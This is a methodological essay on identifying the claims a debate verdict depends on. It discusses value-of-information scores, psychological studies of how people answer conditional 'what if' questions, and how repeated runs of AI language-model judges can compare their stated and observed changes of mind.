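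This rule wrongly excludes some moral principles. In the debate about cycle helmets, one candidate was "Adults should be free to take risks that mainly endanger themselves". Many people test such a principle by asking whether they can accept what it implies in particular cases, including helmets, so they can't fully assess it without at least a provisional view of the helmet law. But the principle isn't a restatement of that view, because it also applies to mountaineering, and an argument about mountaineers could change a judge's mind about cyclists.

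Another possible rule is that settling the claim must leave the debaters something to argue about. This excludes C4, but it also excludes the best cruxes. In the debate between Alaska and Bali, suppose the judge thinks the passport has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and would give Bali a probability of 0.95 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Learning whether it will arrive would remove about 86% of the judge's uncertainty. This is slightly more than C4 removes in the bus-fare debate, so any upper limit on the score that excluded C4 would also exclude the passport. The passport is a good crux because the traveller can settle the claim by phoning the passport office, without having any opinion of Bali.

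The rule about assessing the claim independently is therefore the better one, although applying it takes judgment. It would also keep the top-scoring question from McCaslin and colleagues, which describes AI killing more than a million people without an effective response. That is a smaller version of the outcome they were studying, but people could observe it without first deciding whether extinction would follow. Experimenters who exclude claims by hand should publish the list, because they could easily call an inconvenient crux a restatement.

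### Claims that nobody doubts

The claim "I am not dreaming" has nearly the opposite fault. Suppose the bus-fare judge thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are dreaming, and that if they are, there is no city and V is false. The claim flips the verdict, has a swing of 0.60 and is strictly necessary, so it beats ridership on all three criteria. But learning whether it is true would remove only about 0.00014% of the judge's uncertainty on average, so the value of information already rules it out.

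The test can score only claims that somebody has proposed, and people who look for cruxes tend to propose dramatic ones. McCaslin and colleagues noticed this in their interviews, even though they told experts to name only events that were at least 10% likely. An expert could meet this requirement with an event that was 10% likely given an earlier event in the same chain, so the event's overall probability could be below 10%.

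For a debate, the rule has to apply to whichever answer is less likely. "I am not dreaming" is almost certainly true, so it would pass a rule that only set a minimum for the chance that the claim is true. But if both answers must be at least 10% likely, the rule also excludes C2, even though a debater who has the draft budget should raise it, because the judge thinks there is only a 5% chance of cuts to the bus service.

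The forecasts that McCaslin and colleagues collected show how much the rule could lower a question's score. One of the eight forecasters gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would take away many people's basic freedoms, but would raise their estimated chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster, and without them its average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

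This forecaster's answers are sensible. A 0.5% chance of the event, multiplied by a 10% chance of extinction if it happens, gives 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total estimate of extinction risk. The 10% rule would have excluded this event if it had applied to the forecasters' own probabilities. It would also have excluded the question with the highest average score, which was about a million deaths and an ineffective response, because the forecasters gave that outcome only about a 6% chance.

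The researchers were unsure about the threshold. Experts sometimes think dangers in their own field are more likely than superforecasters do, so an event that an expert puts at 10% may seem much less likely to the people who later score it. The researchers also worried that experts would focus on events near 10% and neglect more likely ones that might be more informative. Both worries favour a higher threshold, which would exclude even more events like the one that mattered so much to the single forecaster. The rule makes sense as advice to people proposing claims, but once a judge has given probabilities, the value of information already takes the event's likelihood into account, so no cut-off is needed.

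Another way to exclude the dream is to consider only claims that at least one debater disputes. But the test would then miss assumptions that the debaters share. If both assume that the city has the legal power to abolish fares, neither will raise the question, but a judge who learned that only the national government could do so might well reverse the verdict.

### Joining claims with "and" or "or"

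Someone who wants a high score can also get it by combining claims into one that restates the verdict. For the judge who thinks either traffic relief or hardship relief would be enough, each claim alone has a POM VOI of 42%, while the combined claim "free buses would cut traffic or relieve hardship" has 100%. For the judge who needs both, joining the claims with "and" raises the score from 40% to 100%.

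McCaslin and colleagues let the experts they interviewed combine events, as long as the result was still a yes-or-no question. Ten of the 25 questions about AI alignment joined different themes in ways the researchers considered unique, eight with "and" and two with "or". The researchers explain that "and" can turn several weak signals into a stronger one, while "or" helps when a strong signal would miss too many relevant scenarios. They suspect that most of the very best questions are combinations, because adding independent information to a good question can usually improve it at least slightly.

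That is true if the judge learns both answers, but it can be false if the judge learns only whether the combined claim is true. Take C1, that ridership would rise by a fifth, and C3, that fares fall mainly on the poor. Suppose the bus-fare judge thinks they are independent, and that their effects simply add up:

| | Fares fall mainly on the poor | Fares do not fall mainly on the poor |
|---|---|---|
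| Ridership would rise by a fifth | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Ridership would not rise that much | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each cell gives the judge's credence in V and has a probability of one quarter. The POM VOI is 12.8% for C1 alone and 14.7% for learning the answers to both questions. It is only 8.4% for "C1 and C3", because a "no" leaves three quite different combinations of answers possible, and 7.4% for "C1 or C3".

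Combining the claims lowers C1's score but raises C3's from 1.5% to 8.4%. A debater who wanted to talk about the poor could therefore attach that topic to ridership and present the combined claim as an important crux. Halpern's requirement that a cause contain nothing inessential fixes this. The experimenter should remove each part of a combined claim, one at a time, and keep only the parts whose removal lowers the score. C3 fails this test because removing it raises the score.

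The top question from McCaslin and colleagues also combines two conditions, a million deaths and an ineffective response. Readers can't tell from its score alone how much of the forecasters' alarm would come from each.

### Testing several claims together

An experimenter can find out how claims work in combination by asking the judge about every combination separately. McCaslin and colleagues did this with four of their best questions: whether AI would take away basic freedoms, whether experts would think extinction-level pathogens feasible, whether AI would cause mass deaths without an effective response, and whether developers would have to shut down a power-seeking AI. Four yes-or-no questions give sixteen scenarios. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each scenario and the chance of extinction if it occurred. The researchers made sure each person's sixteen probabilities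 added up to 100%, and showed each person the overall risk their answers implied.

The group's average estimate of that risk was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four questions resolved "yes", and 0.3 times as high if all four resolved "no". If the pathogens were feasible and the mass deaths occurred, regardless of the other two questions, the estimate would rise to 6.21%. The forecasters gave that combination a 2.82% chance.

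These numbers come from only seven people. Two of them had raised their estimates of the overall risk since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that events in the intervening months could explain this, but so could thinking through the scenarios. If thinking them through caused the increases, then asking about combinations changed the beliefs it was supposed to measure.

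Each extra claim also doubles the number of scenarios in a joint test, because it can be true or false in every existing scenario, so k claims give 2 to the power k scenarios. Testing ten claims one at a time takes 21 answers: the judge's credence in V and, for each claim, their credence in the claim and in V if the claim is true. Testing the ten jointly means asking about 1,024 scenarios, which would take 17 hours at one minute each. McCaslin and colleagues began with 75 questions, which would give more than 10 to the power 22 scenarios.

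The experimenter can't skip any of these scenarios without assuming something about the answer. Suppose V is the proposition that the city's new ticket machines will work with those in the neighbouring city, which they will if both cities choose cards or both choose paper. The judge thinks each city is equally likely to choose either, independently of the other. Learning one city's choice leaves the judge's probability for V at 0.50, so the claim about that choice has zero swing and zero value of information. Learning both choices settles the question. Cases like this exist for any number of claims, where a judge who knows all the answers but one still gives V the same probability as before.

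Such cases are probably rare in real debates, and an experimenter can find ordinary redundancy with much less work. If the judge supposes that the traffic claim is false but keeps the verdict, the experimenter asks what now supports the verdict. The judge names the hardship claim, supposes that it is false too, and changes the verdict. With ten claims this takes at most ten steps, though it could still miss a case like the ticket machines. Testing every pair of ten claims would take 180 scenarios and would find that case, but it would miss one where the verdict changes only when three claims are varied together.

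Redundancy and the zero score in the ticket-machine case are therefore both problems with testing one claim at a time, and testing claims jointly removes them. If a judge needs both traffic and hardship, joint testing would still not find a single crux, because the verdict depends on both claims. It would also still pick out restatements and background certainties, because those errors come from defining a crux by what the verdict depends on.

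Restatements cause even more trouble in a joint test. Once the bus-fare judge supposes that the benefits exceed the costs (C4), their credence in V is 0.98. If they still think ridership is as likely as not to rise by a fifth, the ridership claim can have a swing of at most 0.04. The limit is 0.06 if they suppose that the benefits do not exceed the costs, whereas the claim had a swing of 0.40 when tested on its own. An experimenter who leaves C4 in the set could conclude that nothing else in the debate matters, so they have to remove restatements before the joint test.

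## Asking human judges "what if this were true?"

Every score described so far starts from a judge's answers about a claim that nobody has settled. The cheapest way to get those answers is to ask for them. For C1, the experimenter would ask the bus-fare judge four questions:

1. How likely is it that the city should abolish its bus fares? This is P(V).
2. How likely is it that ridership would rise by a fifth? This is P(C).
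3. Suppose you learned that ridership would rise by a fifth. How likely would you then think it that the city should abolish fares? This is P(V|C).
4. Suppose you learned that ridership would not rise that much. How likely would you then think it? This is P(V|not C).

Each claim needs four answers, but the first question is the same for every claim, so testing ten claims takes 31 answers. Calculating the last answer for each claim, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, would reduce that to 21. Asking for all four lets the experimenter check whether they are consistent.

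### Checking the answers

Suppose the judge answers 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.40. By the law of total probability, the last three answers imply a credence in V of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.68. The judge said 0.60, so at least one answer is wrong.

An experimenter who had asked only the first three questions would not have noticed. They would have calculated the fourth answer as (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / 0.30, or about 0.13, and the swing as 0.67 instead of 0.40. If the judge's only mistake was to overestimate the chance that ridership would rise, this calculation would make the verdict look much more dependent on ridership than it is.

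Some mismatch is harmless. People tend to give round numbers, and a judge who rounds to the nearest tenth can be off by 0.05 on each answer. Four such errors could together produce a gap of up to 0.12 here, so a gap of 0.08 may be due to rounding alone.

If the gap is larger, the experimenter can return the answers to the judge, adjust them or discard them. Returning them is best if the judge is still available. The experimenter explains that the other answers imply a P(V) of 0.68 and asks which answer the judge would like to change, without suggesting one. A judge who forgot about ridership when answering the first question might raise P(V) to 0.68. Another might decide that 0.70 was too optimistic about ridership and lower it to 0.50. Either change removes the gap, but only the first alters the judge's confidence in the verdict. The experimenter should keep the original answers in case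 the judge changed a number only to make the arithmetic work.

If the judge has gone home, the experimenter can look for the set of consistent answers closest to the ones given. One way is to make the sum of the squared changes as small as possible:

| | Judge's answers | Fourth answer calculated | Smallest adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(V) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| P(C1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
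| P(V given C1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| P(V given not C1) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Swing | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The adjustment barely affects the swing, which is reassuring, but it gives four numbers that the judge never stated.

Discarding a judge's answers makes sense when the judge has clearly misread a question, as when both conditional answers are higher than P(V). But an experimenter who discards every inconsistent set will mostly lose judges who find probabilities difficult, and the remaining judges may not be typical.

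The check cannot show whether judges understate how far they would move, because wrong answers can still pass it. Suppose P(V) is 0.60, P(C1) is 0.50, and the judge's credence in V would really go to 0.80 or 0.40 depending on whether C1 is true. If the judge says 0.65 and 0.55 instead, the answers still pass, but C1 no longer appears to flip the verdict and its swing is only 0.10. A judge who ignores the hypothetical questions and says 0.60 every time also passes.

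### Why the conditional questions should be direct

An experimenter could calculate P(V|C) without hypothetical questions by asking how likely it is that V and C are both true and dividing the answer by P(C). *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) tested whether people's own conditional judgments match this ratio.

In the first experiment, 45 Princeton students saw sets of 20 coloured shapes flash up on a screen, too briefly to count them. On separate trials they estimated, for example, the probability that a random shape from the set was red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square assuming it was red. When the correct conditional probability was one third, the students' direct estimates of it averaged 0.35, but dividing their estimate for both properties by their estimate for the assumed one gave an average of 0.70. When the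 correct answer was 0.89, the direct estimates averaged 0.82 and the division gave 1.03, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1.

The division failed mainly because the students overestimated how many shapes had both features and underestimated how many had one. In a second experiment with 45 more students, the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole. For instance, the students' estimates for red squares and for red shapes that weren't square came to more than their estimate for all red shapes.

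The third experiment was closer to a debate, because its participants, 557 internet users, judged future events. In one question, they had to assume that NASA and the European Space Agency would merge by 2030, and estimate how likely a crewed Mars landing would then be by 2050. On average, people gave the condition a probability of 0.46. Other participants gave 0.43 to the condition and the outcome together, and 0.42 to the condition without the outcome. These two should add up to 0.46, but their sum is 0.85. Dividing the probability of the condition and outcome together by the probability of the condition gave an average conditional probability of 0.91, compared with 0.45 when people answered the conditional question directly.

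An experimenter should therefore ask for P(V|C) directly. The 2009 results also support making a forecaster's joint scenarios add up to 100%, as McCaslin and colleagues did with their sixteen, since people would otherwise probably give the separate scenarios too much probability. However, only the experiments with shapes had correct answers. They show that people can judge a proportion they have just seen, which is easier than judging how they would feel about free buses after hearing some piece of news.

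### Learning a fact and supposing it

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared people who learned a fact with people who only supposed it. Their first experiment used 40 Princeton students and five decks of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The students saw each card for about half a second, then drew one at random and placed it face down.

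For half the students, the experimenter uncovered one half of the card, showing, for example, that it was green, and asked for the probability that the animal was a dog. The experimenter asked the other students, who saw neither half, to suppose that the card was green and give the probability of a dog. The researchers paired each student in one group with a student in the other, so that both answered the same questions about the same decks.

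The average answers were almost identical, 0.50 for learning and 0.49 for supposing. But the learners' answers were closer to the true proportions in the deck, with an average error of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for supposing, and the learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs. A second experiment with 40 new students and different decks had similar results, with average errors of 0.13 for learning and 0.21 for supposing, and the learner was again more accurate in 16 pairs.

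The matching averages mean little because the experimenter chose at random whether to ask about dogs or ducks, so answers would average about 0.50 however strongly people responded to the colour. The distance of the answers from 0.50 is more informative, but the students who supposed gave more extreme answers in the first experiment and less extreme ones in the second. These experiments therefore show that supposing makes people less accurate, but not that it consistently makes them move less.

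The third experiment gives much better evidence of that. Sixty students, in three groups of 20, estimated whether Bill Clinton had won or lost swing states in the 1992 presidential election. The first group, the learners, watched the experimenter look up the real result in one state, then judged whether Clinton had the same result in another. The second group made the same judgment after supposing the first state's result, without being told that it was true. The third group judged the second state with no information about the first. Each student did this five times.

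| | Learned the first result | Supposed it | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability for the second state | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Average squared error | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

People who learned a result had an average 0.13 higher than the control group's. People who were asked to suppose it had an average only 0.02 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. They were also no more accurate than somebody who answered 0.50 every time, which guarantees a squared error of 0.25.

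Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may happen because people can't imagine what it would be like to believe the supposed fact. In their example, it is hard to say in advance what else you would believe if you found lions roaming your neighbourhood.

If a judge in a debate has the same difficulty, the stated shift will be smaller than the observed shift, and the experimenter will miss cruxes. But there are at least two other explanations for the election result. First, the learners saw a new real result on every trial, so by the fifth trial they knew how Clinton had done in five states, while the students who supposed never saw any results. Some of the learners' advantage may come from this extra information.

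Second, the groups may have been answering different questions. Winning one state is a sign that a candidate was popular that year, but it doesn't cause the candidate to win another. A student who took "supposing" to mean changing only one state's result would be right to ignore that result when judging another state. The bus-fare judge's answer for C1 similarly falls from 0.80 to 0.68 if the judge holds the bus service fixed.

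A theoretical paper, *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), models a related possibility, that people draw fewer conclusions from a hypothetical than from a known fact. A judge like this would accept for the sake of argument that ridership would rise, but would not conclude that the buses must be frequent. They would also say 0.68, even if the experimenter had clearly asked them to imagine learning the answer.

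### A larger test with balls and bags

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) is the closest later test. It is larger and avoids the problem of the accumulating election results. It reports a preregistered online experiment with 450 people in the UK. A computer chose one of two bags with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the probability that the computer had chosen each bag. One group saw the ball's colour before estimating. Another group gave estimates for one hypothetical colour, and a third gave estimates for both colours on the same screen.

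People who saw the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. The error was 4 points higher for people who considered one hypothetical colour and 2.4 points higher for those who considered both.

Aina and colleagues also measured whether people moved too little. If a ball makes one bag λ times as likely as the other, the correct odds are λ to 1. They estimated the α for which people's odds were roughly λ^α to 1. An α of 1 is correct, and a lower α means people responded too weakly. It was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.63 for people asked about one hypothetical colour, and 0.70 for people asked about both, although the difference between 0.70 and 0.76 was not statistically significant.

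For example, if a ball should raise the probability of one bag from 0.50 to 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1), the α of 0.76 for observed draws gives a probability of about 0.74, and the α of 0.63 for hypothetical draws gives about 0.71. The hypothetical shift is only about a seventh smaller than the observed one, and in the election experiment the difference almost disappeared. Stated shifts probably do understate real ones, but a judge's answers shouldn't be multiplied by a correction factor taken from either experiment.

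The four-question test most resembles the group that considered both colours. Considering both removed all the extra error when the two colours were equally strong evidence, but did not help when one was stronger. C1 is close to the first case, since confirming it would multiply the judge's odds on abolition by 2.67 and refuting it would divide them by 2.25. C2, the claim that the city would not cut bus service, resembles the second case, since confirming it would multiply the odds by only 1.11, while refuting it would divide them by 10.5.

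People in the experiment tended to treat unequal evidence as if it were equal. A judge who did this with C2 might say 0.70 if service is safe and 0.50 if it is not. The judge is 95% sure of C2, so these answers imply a P(V) of 0.69 instead of 0.60, and the coherence check would reveal this particular mistake.

Before collecting data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic experts to predict the effect of considering both colours in advance. Only one expected it to make people less accurate, fourteen expected it to help, and the rest expected no difference. They also decided beforehand to exclude anyone who failed questions on the instructions, which was about 14% of those who finished. For a debate, this would be a fairer way to exclude confused judges than discarding inconsistent answers.

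### When people predict their own change of mind

Published research findings are a harder case than balls drawn from a bag, because they come with arguments and people may have careers invested in them. In McDiarmid's (2021) dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, 1,096 psychologists read summaries of published findings that other laboratories were about to test again. They estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. A randomly chosen group also read how the new studies would work and predicted how their confidence would change after various possible results. Twelve to eighteen months later, all the psychologists read the actual results and gave their estimates again.

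The psychologists changed their minds substantially in the right direction, though by less than a Bayesian model of the evidence implied they should. *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), UC Merced's account of the published research, reports that they also predicted these changes well, moving on average about as far as they had said they would.

This result is much more encouraging than the election experiment, perhaps because the task was more familiar. Psychologists regularly read and interpret studies, and the questions described both the method and the possible results, whereas few students have thought about what a Clinton win in Georgia implies about Tennessee. A judge who has just heard two debaters argue about what higher ridership would mean for the city is probably more like the psychologists. But if the debaters mentioned a claim only in passing,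 the stated shift is less trustworthy because the judge has to work out the claim's implications alone.

The average prediction can be accurate even when individual predictions are far off. If one judge predicts a shift of 0.30 and moves 0.10, while another predicts 0.10 and moves 0.30, the average is exactly right. But the experimenter would have the wrong crux for both judges.

People might also overstate how far they would move. McDiarmid notes that a psychologist could agree that a failed replication should reduce their confidence, then criticize the replication's methods when it contradicts their own view. The published results showed no sign that psychologists did this. But Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, studied how people can avoid changing a belief by adding a new assumption that explains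 the conflicting information. For example, the bus-fare judge may sincerely say that their credence would fall to 0.40 if ridership failed to rise. If a trial of free buses then attracts no new riders, the judge may attribute this to a rainy spring and lower their credence by less than they predicted.

It helps to agree in advance on what would settle the claim. McDiarmid had the psychologists assess the new studies' methods before they knew the results, which makes later objections easier to recognise. The judge could similarly say before the trial whether one year in one city would be enough.

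Most experiments on changes of mind don't ask people to predict how their views will change. In *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, people judged a case of possible abuse as evidence arrived in stages. Their average estimate of the probability that a disorder was present rose from 0.157 to 0.945 after a blood test. To compare predicted and actual shifts, the experimenters could have asked some participants beforehand what they would think if the blood test came back positive.

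### Judges who would not suppose

Some people object to the question. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting state court judges with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. Four were from a Mountain state in the US and four from a Southwestern one. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again if released before trial. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants based on real cases.

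After each decision, the researchers showed the judge how the system's recommendation would have changed if one fact about the defendant had been different, such as one fewer missed court date. They hoped this would show how sensitive the system was to that fact. They also asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

The judges at first took the hypothetical facts as real changes to the defendant's record. Some were baffled that one list of changes made the recommendation stricter and another made it more lenient, since the same defendant could not have both records. When the researchers explained that nothing had really changed, the judges ignored the hypotheticals, and one asked the question that became the paper's title. For the second group of four, the researchers added a live presentation on what the hypotheticals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could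 explain the hypotheticals correctly, but they ignored them too.

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may be partly responsible. Judges often consider whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not how they would rule if the defendant had a different past. But one judge said that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would make them question the system.

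A study of eight judges is too small to show how common this reaction is. It also differs from a crux test, because the hypotheticals were about the system's output and the researchers asked for a decision based on the defendant's real circumstances. It was reasonable for the judges to refuse to change that decision. The earlier misunderstanding is more useful to an experimenter, because while the judges believed the facts had changed, they readily discussed how their decisions might change. One said that a pending charge could certainly make a difference, and another wanted to know what the charge was.

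So these judges could answer "what if" questions when they thought something had happened. An experimenter should record the actual verdict first, tell the judge it will stand, and then ask for a separate verdict on an imagined case. The imagined answer also needs enough detail. "Ridership rose by a fifth" may leave a judge wondering who the new riders were, just as "a pending charge" left the judge wondering about the crime.

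### Wording, order and timing

Small differences in wording don't always matter. In the 2009 shapes experiments, each question was asked both as a probability and as a percentage of the shapes, and the answers differed by only about 0.02 on average. It is probably more important to tell the bus-fare judge that they are imagining learning the answer and may draw any conclusions they like from it. Before asking about fares, the experimenter could also ask what else the judge would then believe about the city. This might prompt the judge to think of the bus timetable, although none of these experiments tested it.

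The order of the questions can affect how consistent the answers are. In *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, participants first gave probabilities for the premises of an argument. They then saw those numbers again while judging the conclusion, and answered the remaining conditional questions last. Showing judges their earlier answers would probably make the four numbers fit together better, so the coherence check would be easier to pass. An experimenter who wants an independent check should hide the earlier answers until all four are in.

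The experimenter should ask for P(V) first, because a question about ridership may make ridership seem more important. The experimenter can then vary the order of the claims between judges and ask half of the judges the "true" question first.

Asking before the debate has a serious drawback. In the vacation debate, the judge had not thought about the passport until Alice mentioned it, so asking beforehand what the judge would think if the passport came late would have made Alice's argument for her. The early answers would also measure what the judge cared about before hearing anybody, rather than what the final verdict depends on. The four questions therefore belong after the debate, in one sitting, since they describe the same state of mind.

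The "what if" questions should probably also come before the judge announces a verdict, because people can be reluctant to admit that they could be moved. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars who had worked on joint studies that brought together opposing sides. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side, and one scholar replied, "I think this is the wrong question to ask." Yet five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

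These scholars may have been right about their results, and those whose theories did well may have been more willing to respond. Isch and colleagues relied on what participants said afterwards instead of measuring their beliefs before and after. Still, asking "Did you change your mind?" can make people defensive. A private request for a probability is easier to answer honestly, because people can go from 0.60 to 0.40 without having to say they were wrong.

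An experimenter can also check the judges' answers by including claims for which the right response is obvious. C4, the claim that the benefits of abolition exceed the costs, works as a check even though it is useless as a crux. A judge who would stay at 0.60 after learning that the costs exceed the benefits is either refusing to suppose it or not paying attention. The experimenter can also include an irrelevant claim, such as that the city's buses are green. A judge who would abandon free buses on learning this is probably changing their answer to be helpful.

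## Asking AI judges, and running them again

If the judge in the bus-fare debate is a person, the experimenter can tell them that ridership would rise by a fifth and see how far they change their mind, but can't then make them forget it and tell them the opposite. A different person has to hear the opposite answer, and that person may care less about ridership.

An AI judge can assess the same debate repeatedly with no memory of earlier sessions, so the experimenter can measure both halves of the swing with one judge. The experimenter gives a language model the transcript with a note that C1 is true, then opens a new session and gives it the same transcript with a note that C1 is false. In another session, the experimenter can ask the model the four "what if" questions and compare its stated shift with the shift observed in the first two sessions.

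### The restart procedure

To test one claim, the experimenter needs six kinds of run, each in a new session:

1. The transcript alone.
2. The transcript, then a referee's finding that C1 is true.
3. The transcript, then a finding that C1 is false.
4. The transcript, then a finding that an irrelevant claim is true, such as that the city's buses are green.
5. The transcript, then a finding that the buses are not green.
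6. The transcript, then the four hypothetical questions.

In the first five kinds of run, the model gives its credence in V and a verdict. The experimenter repeats every kind of run because a language model can respond differently to the same text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour, with 30 responses sampled for each version. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed two of the code's parameters.

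The experimenter needs to run each test in a separate conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had seven models answer a question, rewrite it so that their answer would become a particular target, and then answer the rewritten version. In one arithmetic problem about a box of sweets, the target was 25 pounds. The correct answer to the model's rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

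On these arithmetic problems, the model Mistral Small never reached its target in a new session, but it succeeded 86% of the time when it could still see the earlier exchange, presumably because the exchange contained the target. Another model did worse when it could see the earlier exchange, falling from 92% to 54% on film reviews. An AI judge that has just predicted that C1 would flip its verdict might similarly repeat the prediction when it receives the finding, and agreement between the two shifts would then not show that the prediction was accurate. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which studies language models as legal judges, uses a separate query for each alternative fact to keep the model from comparing them.

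The finding should come after the transcript, and the speeches should stay as they are, because rewriting a speech usually changes several things at once. The text of the finding should also state that a referee has checked the evidence, that the result is reliable information about the real city, and that the model may draw any conclusions it likes.

Runs 4 and 5 are the control arm, which shows how far the judge moves when a referee says anything at all. For this to work, the irrelevant finding must resemble the relevant one in length and tone, and come from the same referee. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, does something similar with 250 cases from law and finance. In each case, one edit to a single fact reverses the correct decision and another leaves it the same, and the two edits change the same type of fact where possible. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026)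 tests AI judges with edits chosen before any judge ran. Earlier research had found that changes of length and formatting move verdicts, so the control arm includes them, since leaving them out would have made the judges look better than they are.

### When the stated and observed shifts disagree

Suppose an AI judge answers the hypothetical questions just as the original bus-fare judge did. Its credence in abolition is 0.60, and it predicts 0.80 if C1 is true and 0.40 if C1 is false. The experimenter then runs it 30 times in each condition, with these invented results:

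| What follows the transcript | Average credence in V | Runs that accept V |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 26 of 30 |
| C1 is true | 0.68 | 29 of 30 |
| C1 is false | 0.52 | 17 of 30 |
| The buses are green | 0.61 | 26 of 30 |
| The buses are not green | 0.60 | 25 of 30 |

The stated swing was 0.40, but the observed swing was 0.16. The judge predicted that refuting C1 would flip its verdict, yet in most runs it still accepted abolition after the refutation. The findings about green buses hardly matter, so the shifts of 0.08 are probably due to ridership.

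Repeated runs also make a flip a matter of degree. The share of runs that accept abolition falls from 87% to 57% when C1 is false, a drop of 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a model's behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They leave out anything in between, which would include C1.

The experimenter can find out more by asking two further questions at the end of each run, after the model has given its verdict: how likely is C1, and how likely is it that the city's buses are frequent? The original judge thought frequent buses had a probability of 0.50, rising to 0.80 on learning that C1 was true. At least three different problems could produce the credence of 0.68:

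| How the judge takes the finding that C1 is true | Credence in C1 | Credence that buses are frequent | Credence in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It only partly believes the referee | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| It treats the finding as a rule of the exercise | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| It believes the finding, but mispredicted the effect | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A judge that only partly believes the referee, or that accepts C1 without inferring anything about the bus service, may still have predicted its shift accurately. In either case, the experimenter should reword the finding and run the judge again. The prediction is wrong only in the last row.

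For an AI judge, the observed shift is the better measure of a crux once the finding works as intended. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model's prediction of its own behaviour is not useful in itself, since one could run the experiment instead. But predictions require far fewer runs. Measuring the observed shift for ten claims takes 20 findings, or 600 runs at 30 each, whereas the four-question test takes only 31 answers. An experimenter could test a few claims both ways and, if the results agree, use predictions for the rest. AI judges are also convenient for trying out different wordings of the hypothetical questions before putting them to people, who can't start again.

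### Asking a model to name its own crux

Asking the judge what would change its verdict would be quicker still. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, a similar question. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and rooms, and whether a patient had heart disease from four facts such as blood pressure. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model to change the facts so that it would have predicted the opposite, then gave it the new facts in a new session.

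Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible combinations of facts, so the researchers could ask a model for a prediction on every one. They then knew exactly where its answers changed, and therefore the smallest edit that would have changed a given answer.

When the models could make any change, they nearly always found one that flipped their answer. On the income task, 97% of the changes worked on average. But the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, yet it overshot the nearest successful change by 16% of the full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. To make a house expensive enough, it chose the largest one available in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

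The researchers also asked for the smallest change that would work, and explained how they would measure it. The models then changed too little, and on the income task the share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time on average across the three tasks, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

An AI judge that made the same mistakes would be bad at identifying its own cruxes. If the debaters asked it an open question about what would make it reject free buses, it might answer that the scheme would bankrupt the city and help nobody. That finding would certainly flip the verdict, but the debaters would learn almost nothing from the answer, just as they would from C4, the claim that the benefits exceed the costs. If they asked for the least that would change its mind, the judge might say a rise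 in ridership of a tenth instead of a fifth, and then still accept abolishing fares when it received that finding. The debaters would have wasted their time arguing over a claim that didn't change the verdict.

Mayne and colleagues tested simple explanations for the failures. Unstable answers did not explain most of them for Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91.4% of the model's failed edits failed under every wording. Difficulty measuring the size of a change did not seem to be the problem either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four alternatives when asked to. The researchers also read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning on the house-price task. The reasoning was about some other model's predictions, never about how the DeepSeek model itself would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from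 21.4% to 23.3%.

Unlike with these tables, nobody can list every version of a debate, or say whether refuting the claim about ridership is a smaller change than refuting the claim about the poor. An experimenter therefore can't measure how far a judge's proposed crux overshoots. Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail with two to four facts to struggle even more in complicated settings, which seems likely if the judge has to invent the crux.

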